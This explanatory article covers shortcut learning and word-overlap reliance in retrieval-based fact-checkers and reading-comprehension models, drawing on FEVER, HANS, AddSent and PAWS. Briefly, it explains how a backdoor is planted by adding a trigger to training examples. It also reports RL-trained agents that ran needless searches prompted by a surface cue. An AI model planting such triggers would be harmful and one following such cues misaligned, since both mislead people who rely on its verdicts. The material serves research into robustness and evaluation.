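# Shortcut learning and reliance on wording in retrieval-based fact-checking systems

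## How a retrieval-based fact-checker works and where wording enters

A retrieval-based fact-checker is software that searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a claim, then judges whether those passages support the claim, refute it or leave it open. Its models learn from labelled examples, and a model can score well on them by picking up patterns of wording that happen to go with the right answer. Researchers call this shortcut learning. A fact-checker that relies on such patterns may change its verdict when someone rewords a claim without changing its meaning, or keep its verdict when a small edit reverses the facts.

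*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical design as two modules. A retriever finds the documents in a collection that are most relevant to a claim, and a verifier predicts a label from the claim and those documents. Thorne (2022) argued in *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims* that automated systems should have to find evidence before they judge a claim, because human fact-checkers do. The usual labels are supported, refuted and not enough information. In *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2022) prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because most systems never check whether the evidence itself is reliable.

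### One claim, from query to ranked passages

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a large dataset of claims about Wikipedia, includes the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". The claim is false because Kauai belongs to Hawaii, and the sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" is enough to refute it. The system has to find that sentence, or another that refutes the claim, among millions.

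The simplest systems use the claim itself as the search query. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a fact-checker that puts the claim in lower case, drops common words, and looks for passages that contain any of the remaining words. For this claim, those are roughly "fiji", "largest", "island" and "kauai".

BM25, a standard keyword method, then gives each passage points for every query word it contains:

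score = sum over shared words of IDF × tf / (tf + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the length of the passage and A is the average passage length in the collection. IDF, the inverse document frequency, measures how rare the word is. In its simplest form, it is the logarithm of the ratio of the total number of passages in the collection to the number that contain the word. The constants k and b are often set to 1.2 and 0.75.

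Suppose a collection holds a million passages, of which 100 contain "Kauai", 50,000 contain "largest" and 50,000 contain "island". "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian island" and "Greenland is the largest island in the world" each share two words with the claim. If both passages have average length, the Kauai passage scores about 5.5 and the Greenland passage about 2.7, entirely because "Kauai" is rarer than "largest". If the Kauai sentence is instead part of a passage four times the average length, and each matching word still occurs once, that passage scores only about 2.5 and ranks below the Greenland passage. Repeating a word raises the score, but only up to a limit. In a passage of average length, ten mentions of a word add a little under twice as much to the score as one.

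BM25 ignores word order, so "Kauai's largest island is Fiji" would retrieve the same passages as "Fiji's largest island is Kauai." It also matches exact strings, so "Fijian" does not count as a match for "Fiji" unless the system trims word endings first.

Dense retrieval is meant to avoid this problem. A neural network called an encoder turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the encoder that Pavlíček and colleagues use). Training moves the vectors of related texts closer together. To compare a claim with a passage, the system computes the dot product of their vectors by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results.

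The passage "No land mass in the Fijian archipelago exceeds Viti Levu in area" refutes the claim but shares no content word with it, so BM25 scores it zero. In an invented example, an encoder that represents each text with three numbers maps the claim to (0.9, 0.4, 0.1), the Viti Levu passage to (0.8, 0.5, 0.3) and the Greenland sentence to (0.1, 0.9, 0.4). The dot product with the claim is 0.72 + 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.95 for Viti Levu and 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.49 for Greenland, so the Viti Levu passage ranks first despite having no content word in common with the claim. A real encoder might rank the two the other way. Many systems instead use cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling every vector to length one.

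Keyword and dense search miss different passages, so builders often run both and merge the two ranked lists. The common merging rule scores a passage 1/(60 + its rank) on each list and adds the scores, so a passage ranked high on both lists beats one that only a single method found.

A re-ranker then reorders the retrieved passages. Dense search is fast because an encoder can process every passage before anyone makes a claim. A typical re-ranker is a cross-encoder, which must process the claim together with each passage and can therefore weigh how particular words in one relate to particular words in the other. This is too slow for millions of passages but practical for a few dozen. In the system of Pavlíček and colleagues, each search returns at most 40 candidates, and the verifier receives at most eight.

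### The verdict as inference

Developers usually treat the last step as natural language inference, a task older than automated fact-checking. A model receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. In fact-checking, the evidence is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. Entailment gives "supported", contradiction gives "refuted", and the remaining case gives "not enough information".

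"Viti Levu is the largest island in Fiji" contradicts the running claim, because only one island can be the largest. "Kauai has many beaches" neither entails nor contradicts it. "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" contradicts it only for a reader who already knows that Hawaiian islands are not in Fiji. It is hard to decide how much outside knowledge a verifier may use, and Thorne and colleagues had to give their annotators a rule for it. They advised that "Shakira is a Colombian singer" should not refute "Shakira is Canadian", since a person can hold two citizenships, so a refutation would need more explicit evidence.

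Fact-checking also differs from ordinary inference in where the premise comes from. An inference benchmark supplies it, typically as a single sentence, whereas a fact-checker has to retrieve it and may pass irrelevant or incomplete passages to the verifier. The first FEVER system, which used word-frequency search and a small neural inference model, gave the right label for 50.91% of test claims, but for only 31.87% when a supported or refuted verdict also had to come with the right evidence. A correct verdict therefore does not guarantee that the system found the evidence for it, although some of the gap comes from the scoring. Ordinary annotators had found only about 72% of the evidence sentences that more thorough annotators found with no time limit, so the system could cite a good sentence and get no credit.

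In current systems the verifier is often a general language model working from written instructions, and ordinary code may alter its answer. The model in Pavlíček and colleagues' fact-checker returns a verdict, a stance and confidence for each passage, and a written justification. A program then checks that these are consistent. For the FEVER claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country, the system retrieved the sentence that refutes it. The model wrote in its justification that the claim was refuted, but gave "supported" as its verdict. The program found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

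### Where the test claims come from

Most of what researchers know about wording in fact-checkers comes from a few datasets, so it matters who chose the words in them.

Thorne and colleagues built FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) from the introductory sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. An annotator received one sentence, with background on the terms it linked to, and wrote short claims that each contained a single fact. Annotators then altered the claims in six ways: paraphrasing them, negating them, swapping in a similar or a dissimilar entity or relation, or making them more general or more specific. In trials, most annotators struggled to write negations that did more than add "not", so the researchers gave them examples and highlighted the word in the interface to discourage its use.

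In a separate step, an annotator who knew the page but not the original sentence searched Wikipedia for evidence on each claim and chose one of the three labels. The dataset has 185,445 claims, averaging 9.4 words and punctuation marks. About 55% of the training claims are supported, while the development and test sets hold the three labels in equal numbers. This procedure is cheap and gives clean labels, but the writers of false claims often chose the wording while following an instruction to make the claim false. Researchers therefore later tested whether a model can predict FEVER verdicts from the claims alone.

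*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims that people had actually made and 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated, with evidence in the form of questions and answers. One annotator extracted the claim from a journalist's article and added any context it needed to stand alone. Another wrote questions about it and answered them from web pages, using a search tool restricted to pages published before the claim. A third saw only the claim and the question-answer pairs and gave a verdict. If the second and third annotators disagreed, new annotators repeated the work, and the researchers discarded claims that still produced disagreement. They also added a fourth verdict for conflicting evidence and for claims that mislead by leaving out context.

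The claims are real, but annotators edited them for clarity. Annotators also wrote some of the evidence. Of the answers, 53% are extracts from a source and 26% are in the annotator's own words. In the test set, 62% of the claims are refuted, which reflects the fact that journalists mostly check things they suspect are false. Developers can search the live web or a stored collection that, according to *ClaimCheck* (2025), holds roughly 1,000 web articles per claim.

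### Systems that choose their own searches

A fixed pipeline searches once, using the claim as its query. Many language-model systems from 2025 and 2026 instead let the model write the queries and choose when to stop. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes the general loop, in which the model writes out what information is missing, issues a query, receives passages, and repeats these steps until it judges that it has enough to answer.

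*FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) is an early version for fact-checking. At every step, the model either gives a verdict or writes another search query, depending on how confident it is, up to a fixed number of searches. The evidence set starts out empty, so the first decision rests entirely on what the model learned in training, and a confident model can return a verdict without searching. Xie and colleagues count this as a saving, but it complicates checking whether a verdict follows from evidence. One of the variants they tried forces at least one search.

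Later systems use the same loop with different tools. The biomedical agent in *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (2026) searches the PubMed database of medical papers, receives up to five papers at a time and has to write its report after at most five searches. The agent that Pavlíček and colleagues tested can choose between keyword, dense and combined search, open passages to read them, call the re-ranker, and select the passages that go to the verifier.

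Letting an agent write its own queries and search repeatedly does not clearly improve its verdicts. In one comparison on 293 claims, the agent made four to seven model calls per claim, against about one for a single search, and was no more accurate, whether the collection was tiny or held millions of passages. The comparison used only one fairly small model, with 9 billion parameters, so a stronger model might well search better. Any such system does reach the evidence differently from a single search. The model rewrites the claim into queries, and each later query depends on the passages that earlier ones retrieved.

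### Three places where wording can act

The verifier receives the claim as a string of words. "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" and "Fiji has no other island as large as Kauai" assert the same thing, but the second contains a negation and lacks the word "largest". A verifier that worked only from meaning would treat them alike. Some systems depend on particular words by design. In Pavlíček and colleagues' system, a claim that contains "said", "announced" or "according to" triggers an extra check on who made the statement, and that check can cancel the verdict.

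The claim also serves as a search query, either directly or after a model rewrites it. If "largest" is changed to "as large as", the Greenland sentence loses one of its two BM25 matches. Missing words matter too. Thorne and colleagues chose the Kauai example because nothing in the claim points to "Hawaiian". Schlichtkrull and colleagues saw the practical effect when they inspected a tiny sample of 20 AVeriTeC claims by hand. Searching with the claim and machine-written questions found useful evidence for 9 of them, and they estimated that the annotators' own questions would have found it for 16.

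The third place is the evidence text. Its wording affects whether the retriever and re-ranker, which may favor literal matches, rank a passage near the top, and how the verifier then judges that passage. "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" and "Hawaii's most ancient island is Kauai" state the same fact, but a system could treat them differently at either stage.

Rewording a claim therefore changes both the query and the verifier's input. If the verdict flips, the system may have retrieved different passages, or the verifier may have judged the same passages differently. Telling these apart requires a record of what the verifier received. Pavlíček and colleagues kept such a record for their small collections of annotated evidence. They examined 34 claims that the system had wrongly labelled "not enough information" and found that the verifier had received the complete evidence for 33 of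 them.

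## What counts as a shortcut and what is a legitimate clue

When a verifier has the complete evidence and still gives the wrong verdict, the error alone does not show whether it used a shortcut or applied the right inference incorrectly. Accuracy on ordinary test data does not reveal a shortcut either, because a shortcut gives the right answer there most of the time.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. They reach this definition by narrowing down the rules a model could follow. Only some rules fit the training data, and only some of those also work on new examples from the same source, which is what a standard test set contains. The rules that pass both tests include the one the developers intended and shortcuts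 that give the same answers on those examples. Only examples that differ systematically from the training data can distinguish the intended rule from the shortcuts.

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A model could sort these pictures by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and all three rules also work on new pictures with the same layout. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the researchers controlled for where the shapes appeared. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the right rule. The researchers accept that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", though people often have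 clear expectations about it.

### Artefacts, reliance, stored knowledge and adversarial examples

An artefact is a property of a dataset. If the people who wrote a dataset's false claims often used "not", the word correlates with the label "refuted" in that dataset, whether or not anyone trains a model on it. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that data collection creates from correlations that already exist in the world. Water birds spend more time near water, so a model that should classify birds by their features can learn to use the background instead. That correlation is not an artefact and more careful sampling would not remove it, but it can mislead a model as badly as an artefact can.

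A model trained on data that contains an artefact does not necessarily rely on it. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained language-model agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, and varied how often a surface cue in the prompt matched the type of task. It then measured how often the agents ran needless searches on maths problems. The cue caused these searches when it matched the task type in 80% or more of the training examples, but the effect largely disappeared at 70% or below. The paper leaves open whether other cues have a similar threshold. In natural language inference, *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) likewise found that models trained on data full of artefacts could still learn to take the premise into account.

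To detect reliance on a cue, researchers need examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer. *UNMASK* (2026) collects such examples, measures how often the model still predicts the label that usually goes with the cue, and compares this rate with the rate on examples that lack the cue. For "not", this would mean taking claims that contain the word but are not refuted, and checking whether the verifier wrongly rejects them more often than claims without the word.

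A model can also judge a claim from stored knowledge. A language model that learned in training that Kauai belongs to Hawaii can reject "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" however the claim is worded, so its verdict does not depend on a lexical cue, but it does bypass the evidence. A model that predicts verdicts well from claims alone may therefore be using artefacts, knowledge, or both.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a model fail. Geirhos and colleagues attribute such failures at least partly to shortcuts, because the alterations can target patterns that the model uses to predict the label. Shortcuts also cause errors when nobody is attacking the model. In a backdoor attack, someone deliberately plants an artefact in the training data by adding a trigger to a few examples and giving them all the same label.

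### The argument that no single word should predict the label

If artefacts are suspect links between wording and labels, someone has to decide which links are suspect. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in a language-understanding task, every link between a single word and a label is spurious.

1. The meaning of a sentence comes from combining its words, and one word on its own carries little information about the whole.
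2. A competent reader therefore does not judge a text by the presence of one word. "Amazing" appears in glowing film reviews, but also in sarcastic ones and after "not".
3. A dataset that measures understanding should not reward a rule that a competent reader would reject.
4. In such a dataset, then, the presence of any one word should leave every label equally likely.

They call a task that meets this last condition a competency problem. They argue that any departure from the condition reflects how people choose words and doesn't show whether a machine understands language. This applies even to the word "amazing", which may well correlate with positive sentiment in a random sample of real reviews.

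They also show why human-made datasets tend to break the condition. If an annotator draws claims from a perfectly balanced pool with two labels but discards a fraction r of the supported claims that contain "not", refuted claims make up 1/(2 − r) of the remaining claims with "not". When r is one half, that share is two thirds. Collecting more claims from the same annotator doesn't change the share and only makes the imbalance easier to detect.

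Their test for an artefact is a standard one for proportions:

z = (p − p0) / √(p0 × (1 − p0) / n)

In this formula, n is the number of times the word occurs, p is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p0 is the share expected if the word were unrelated to the label. Gardner and colleagues applied this test to SNLI, a large inference dataset with three balanced labels, so p0 was one third. Because they tested about 28,000 words, they divided their significance level of 0.01 by that number, which set the z threshold at about 5.

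Suppose a word occurs 300 times in a dataset of claims balanced across three labels, and 150 of those occurrences are in refuted claims. Then p is 0.5, the square root is 0.027, and z is 0.167 / 0.027, or about 6.1, so the word counts as an artefact. If it occurred only 30 times, still half of them in refuted claims, z would be about 1.9 and the test would not flag it. With 30,000 occurrences, a share of just 35% would be enough for z to reach 6.1. This is how words as common as "for" and "to" came out with the strongest statistical link to SNLI's neutral label. In an unbalanced dataset, such as FEVER's training claims, p0 would have to be the label's actual share.

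A high z does not show that a model relies on a word, so Gardner and colleagues tested reliance separately. They gave trained models single words as input and compared the 50 words most strongly linked to each label with the 50 most weakly linked. The SNLI model gave the matching label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the strongly linked words. For a model trained on a much smaller inference dataset, the difference was only 2 points. Gardner and colleagues concede that one-word inputs are unnatural and that a model may treat the same word differently inside a sentence.

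### Objections to the premises

The claim that meaning comes from combining words is hard to dispute, but it supports a stricter condition than the one Gardner and colleagues propose. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, point out that context can reverse the meaning of a phrase just as it can reverse the meaning of a word. Their toy training set has four reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. A model can still memorise the word pairs, and it will then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

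Balancing pairs of words as well still leaves the same problem with longer phrases. Once every combination of words up to the length of the longest text is balanced, the dataset has no pattern left for a model to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that removing some spurious correlations can help a model generalise, but they argue that balancing cannot remove all of them and still leave something to learn, or at least that nobody has shown that it can.

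The premise about competent readers conflates two kinds of dependence. A reader who ignored "not" would be a poor reader. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish the two kinds using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that, in an example with both the word and the label, replacing the word with another that fits would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to an example with neither the word nor the label would produce the label.

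A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. Negation scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. In one of their examples, the premise is that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow". The hypothesis contradicts the premise, but a reader can't tell what the label should be if "not" is blanked out. A competent reader therefore needs the word, but also needs the rest of the text.

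An experiment by Joshi and colleagues suggests that this distinction matters for trained models too. They gradually erased information from a model's internal representations of inference examples. When they erased information about word overlap, which they also class as necessary but not sufficient, accuracy dropped sharply on the difficult examples where high overlap did not mean entailment. Erasing information about an irrelevant "!!" that they had planted in the data made no significant difference.

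Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, challenges the inference that if a task requires understanding, each label should be equally likely given any single word. His examples are short restaurant reviews such as "the pizza was delicious". If 80% of pizza reviews are positive and 80% of sushi reviews are negative, "pizza" predicts the label, even though swapping it for "sushi" would not change any review's sentiment. If writers instead negate exactly half of their positive reviews ("isn't disappointing") and half of their negative ones ("isn't delicious"), neither "isn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label, although changing either one reverses the sentiment. Equal probabilities therefore do not identify the words that should make no difference. They are also very unlikely to arise, because people would have to call good food "not disappointing" as often as "delicious".

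Eisenstein recommends focusing on words that predict the label even though changing them should not change the label. Identifying these words requires knowledge of the task, because word counts cannot show whether a change should affect the label. Even this approach does not explain why researchers distrust a link between negation and a label more than a link between "delicious" and a label, since changing either word can reverse the sentiment.

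The part of the argument that holds up is good advice for building test sets, which is largely how Gardner and colleagues present it. They grant that a system whose only job is to classify film reviews accurately would do well to use the word "amazing". A fact-checker has a practical job too, but people also expect its verdicts to rest on evidence, so neither the standard for test sets nor accuracy alone fits it exactly.

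### Four cases from fact-checking

Fiji joined the United Nations in 1970. A sentence stating this refutes "Fiji did not join the United Nations in 1970" and supports "Fiji did not join the United Nations in 1990". A verifier that rejects every claim containing "did not" gets the second one wrong. A verifier that skips over "did not" gets both wrong, because it reads each claim as its opposite. So the words are a legitimate clue to what the claim asserts, but using them to choose a verdict without checking the evidence is a shortcut. Deleting "did not" changes the correct verdict, so a test that deletes it and expects the same verdict would be a bad test.

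Relying on negation words is a shortcut that can look deceptively good on a benchmark. FEVER's annotators were instructed to negate claims, and *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation words correlate with contradiction in crowdsourced inference data but not in text written under more natural conditions.

"Viti Levu is larger than Australia" is a harder case, because most adults would reject it without looking anything up. Schwartz and Stanovsky defend this kind of default. They argue that writers leave most of the context unstated, so readers have to fill it in with what is usually true, and that balancing a dataset until such defaults disappear would remove useful knowledge. In their example, a model asked who the US president is, with no further context, should name the current president, who was Joe Biden when they wrote in 2022. The same answer would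 be wrong for a question about 2019 or about the television series *The West Wing*, and it has been wrong for the present since January 2025. They suggest that a model should often abstain or ask for more context when it is unsure, and a fact-checker can already abstain by answering "not enough information."

Whether rejecting the Australia claim from memory is a shortcut depends on the rule the model uses. A model that has learned roughly how large both islands are will reject the claim in any wording and accept the reverse, so its rule generalises well. A model that rejects whatever sounds odd will also reject the true claim "Wombats produce cube-shaped droppings".

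Relying on memorized facts, even accurate ones, is a problem in a system that is supposed to base its verdicts on evidence. The user may see a citation that played no part in the verdict, and an outdated fact can override a current source. But a verifier also needs background knowledge, as FEVER's Kauai example showed. A workable rule might allow stored knowledge to help interpret a passage but not to replace one, though these uses will be hard to separate in practice.

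If posts with capital letters and words like "shocking" are false more often than other posts across social media, and not just in one dataset, then sensational style carries real information about whether a post is true. But "SHOCKING: Fiji joined the United Nations in 1970!!!" is as true as the plain version, and the same evidence sentence supports both. Like the word "pizza" in Eisenstein's example, the style predicts the label but should not affect it. A verifier that rates the claim as less likely to be true because of the capitals is using a shortcut, even if this raises its average accuracy.

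Style could be a reasonable clue for a tool with a different job, such as deciding which of ten thousand posts a journalist should check first. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the same point about birds. If the task were to classify them by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's own features would be spurious. The case is less clear-cut for the style of the evidence than for the style of the claim. A human fact-checker might trust a breathless blog less than a national statistics office. If a system has to weigh the reliability of its sources, tone may be useful, but anyone can change their tone, and the publisher's record is probably more informative.

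In retrieval, a single word can be a legitimate clue. In the worked BM25 example, the passage about Kauai outranked the one about Greenland only because "Kauai" is a rare word. A retriever has to find passages about the same things as the claim, and a shared rare name is a strong sign of that, even though relying on it resembles the single-word rules that Gardner and colleagues object to. Replacing "Kauai" with "Maui" in the claim would change which passages are relevant, so the name is necessary in the sense of Joshi and colleagues. Similarly, a director's name is irrelevant to the sentiment of a film review but essential in a search for facts about that director.

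A matching name is a useful clue, but it isn't enough to make a passage relevant. "Kauai has many beaches" contains the island's name but doesn't help check the claim, while a useful passage might call the island by its nickname, the Garden Isle. A retriever that ranks the first passage higher only because it contains the exact name treats a name match as proof of relevance. The same match does more harm in the verifier if it treats a passage as support merely because the passage and the claim mention the same island.

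### The intended basis of the verdict

Researchers object to spurious correlations for different reasons. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers and recorded the reasons each gave. The objections included that the correlation would not hold on new data (126 papers), that it was irrelevant to the task (104), that it raised social or ethical harms (80), and that a human would not use it (53). Papers could give more than one reason, and only 12 relied on a causal definition. These reasons can conflict. Sensational style, for example, is irrelevant to whether a claim is true, but it might predict falsehood on new data, and people do use it.

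Bell and Wang also observe that no rule holds under every possible condition, so saying that a rule fails to generalise means little unless the conditions are specified. Geirhos and colleagues' definition leaves the same choice open, because someone has to decide which harder test counts. For a fact-checker, that choice depends on what its developers intend the verdict to be based on. If they intend it to be based on what the claim asserts and what the retrieved passages establish, a cue is a shortcut when the verdict follows it even though the claim and passages together point to a different answer. The same cue can be a legitimate clue if the developers intend a different basis for the verdict.

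## Word overlap as a substitute for understanding in question answering and inference

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers built several tests of natural language inference and reading comprehension, where a model answers a question from a passage. In these tests, relying on shared words leads to the wrong answer. The models they tested are long obsolete, but the results still matter because they showed how much of a high benchmark score could come from matching words, and because later researchers have reused the test sets on language models.

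### A false lead that shares the question's words

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, contains 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a stretch of text in the paragraph. Systems receive an F1 score, which gives partial credit when the predicted answer shares some words with the correct one. By 2017 the best system scored 84.7, compared with 91.2 for people.

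Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, kept the questions and answers and added one sentence to the end of each paragraph. Their procedure, AddSent, has four steps:

1. A program changes key words in the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
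2. It picks a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
3. It turns the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowdworkers fix the grammar and discard any sentence that would change the correct answer. Up to five versions remain, and AddSent uses whichever one hurts the model most.

The added sentence is about a different company and a different market, so it doesn't answer the question, but the average F1 of 16 published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5, though much of that drop comes from taking the worst of several attempts, which picks up people's occasional mistakes. When Jia and Liang instead added one approved sentence chosen at random, human F1 fell by only 3.4 points, while the models' average still fell to about 47. In cases where one of their four main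 models had been right and then went wrong, the new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

Word overlap explains much of this, but not all of it. The models made fewer errors when the original paragraph closely matched the question. For one model, 41.5% of the paragraphs it still got right shared four consecutive words with the question, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. In another version of the test, a program searched for ten common English words that would confuse the model, ignoring grammar and without taking words from the question. The average F1 of the four main models still fell to 46.1.

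Retraining made one model look more robust than it was. When Jia and Liang added such sentences to its training paragraphs, its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. The score fell to 39.2 when they moved the added sentence to the start of the test paragraphs and used a new list of fake answers. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the fake answers it had seen in training.

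A fact-checker can have this problem even without an adversary, because its retriever may return sentences like the Greenland one in the BM25 example.

### Answering without the question or the passage

A cruder test is to remove the useful information from either the question or the passage. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained models on data in which they had either assigned questions at random or replaced the passages with random text that had the candidate answers scattered through it. If a dataset requires a model to combine the question and the passage, the model's scores should fall sharply.

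On some datasets, scores barely changed when part of the input was removed. The Children's Book Test removes a word from a sentence and supplies the 20 preceding sentences as the passage. When the missing word was a preposition, one model scored 56.9% without the passage and 55.2% with it, presumably because grammar and common phrases narrow down the options. On Who-did-What, where the missing word is a person's name in a news article, another model scored 52.2% with no usable question and 67.0% with the full input. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that it had memorised facts about the people named, which would mean it was relying on stored knowledge. On a similar dataset built from CNN articles, which replaces names with anonymous markers, the same model fell from 77.8% to 38.3% without the question and to 25.6% without the passage.

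SQuAD did well on this test. F1 was 79.1 with the full input, 14.8 with only the passage and 4.0 with only the question. The question-only score is low partly because of the format, since a model can hardly copy an answer from a passage it hasn't seen. But a dataset can require both inputs and still reward models for matching words between them. Jia and Liang had already broken SQuAD systems by exploiting such matches. The claim-only baseline in fact-checking has the same limitation, because a model that can't predict verdicts from claims alone may still treat overlap between claim and evidence as support.

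### The same words with a different meaning

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that inference models were following the rule "if all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, the premise entails it". To test this, they built HANS, a test set containing examples where the rule works and examples where it fails.

Take the premise "The senators were helped by the managers" and two hypotheses:

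- "The managers helped the senators."
- "The senators helped the managers."

Each hypothesis has five words, counting "the" twice, and all five appear in the premise, so word overlap is 100% in both cases. The only other words in the premise, "were" and "by", make the sentence passive, so the senators received the help and the managers gave it. The first hypothesis therefore follows from the premise and the second does not. A model that only checks for shared words must give both the same answer. If that answer is "entailment", the model will get every pair of the first kind right and every pair of the second kind wrong.

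BERT, a leading language model at the time, did this. After training on MNLI, a standard inference dataset with 392,702 training pairs, it scored 100% on 1,000 passive pairs of the first kind and 0% on 1,000 passive pairs of the second kind.

The senators might also have helped the managers, so it is debatable whether the premise contradicts the second hypothesis or leaves it open. McCoy and colleagues avoided the issue by scoring only whether a model answered "entailment" or something else. A fact-checker cannot do this because it must choose between "refuted" and "not enough information".

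HANS also tests two narrower versions of the rule. In the first, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". In the second, a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". A verifier that followed the second version could take an article about what happens if a minister resigns as evidence that the minister resigned.

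BERT scored 84% on MNLI's test set. On HANS, it scored 95% to 99% when the hypothesis followed from the premise and 4% to 16% when it didn't. Guessing would score 50%. HANS is somewhat hard for people too. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on both kinds of pair (75% and 77%), whereas people following the overlap rule would do much worse when the hypothesis didn't follow.

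*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) shows the same weakness in models that decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. Its dataset contains pairs such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". A program swapped words within real sentences, a language model filtered out unnatural results, and five people judged whether each pair meant the same thing. A BERT model trained on pairs of Quora questions scored 90.5% on ordinary Quora pairs and 33.5% on the scrambled ones. About 31% of the scrambled Quora pairs are paraphrases, so a model that called every pair a paraphrase would have done about as well.

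### Why training favours matching

McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs in MNLI that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so a model following the rule would be right about 89% of the time when it applies. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these with a second crude rule about negation. That leaves 128 of almost 400,000 training pairs as evidence that overlap is not entailment. Training changes a model in whatever way reduces its total error, and getting these 128 pairs right barely reduces it.

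PAWS gives a similar explanation. Of about 400,000 Quora question pairs, only about 1,000 contain the same words in both questions, and 80% of those are paraphrases, so models trained on this data see few pairs that have the same words but different meanings.

Both teams then added the missing kinds of examples to the training data. Adding about 12,000 scrambled pairs raised BERT's score on scrambled Quora pairs from 33.5% to 85.0% and didn't change its score on ordinary pairs. With 30,000 HANS-style pairs added, BERT got nearly everything in HANS right. BERT was therefore able to use word order, but its original training data had rarely required it to. The scrambled pairs raised accuracy only from 29% to 30% for a much simpler model that mostly ignores word order.

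The HANS result looks less impressive when the new training examples omit one kind of passive pair. McCoy and colleagues repeated the training without passive pairs in which the hypothesis follows from the premise, but kept those in which it does not. BERT then scored 0% on the omitted kind, which it had previously got entirely right. When they instead omitted the pairs in which the hypothesis does not follow, BERT scored 0% on those. It seems to have learned a new shortcut, giving passive premises whichever label it had seen with them.

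Models rely on shortcuts partly because counterexamples are rare and partly because they learn simple rules sooner. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made two versions of the same SQuAD questions. One question asks "When did Luther graduate?" The hard version of the passage says that he entered university in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506, so the model has to recognise that receiving a degree means graduating. The easy version omits the sentence with 1501, so the model only needs to find a date.

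BERT reached an F1 of 90 on its training questions after 250 steps with the easy versions and 350 with the hard ones. To reach 91, it needed 96 of the units in its last layer for the easy versions and 384 for the hard ones. BiDAF, an older model, scored 69 on hard test questions after training only on hard ones, but 55 when 90% of its training questions were easy. Lai and colleagues conclude that once a model has fitted the easy questions, training does less to teach it the harder skill. The experiment isolates the effect well, although the paraphrases came from machine translation. In a small manual check, 30 of 36 answerable hard questions required the model to recognise a paraphrase.

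Models rely on some shortcuts more than others, even when all of them work equally well. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, trained models on questions that every shortcut under study could solve, then tested them on questions where only one still worked. Models that had to copy their answers from a passage relied most on position, looking for the answer in the first sentence, and word matching came second at best. In multiple-choice tests, models ended up relying more on a single word that correlated with correct options than on overlap with the passage. Shinoda and colleagues had identified that word using Gardner and colleagues' test for artefacts, and in one dataset it was "and".

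Early in training the order was reversed, with overlap ahead. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that models of this type may detect repeated words almost from the start, because they compare every word of the input with every other. Learning that "and" goes with correct answers in one dataset takes hundreds of steps. If this explanation is right, removing individual words from a dataset would not remove the tendency to rely on overlap, which a model can learn from almost any data where matching texts tend to agree.

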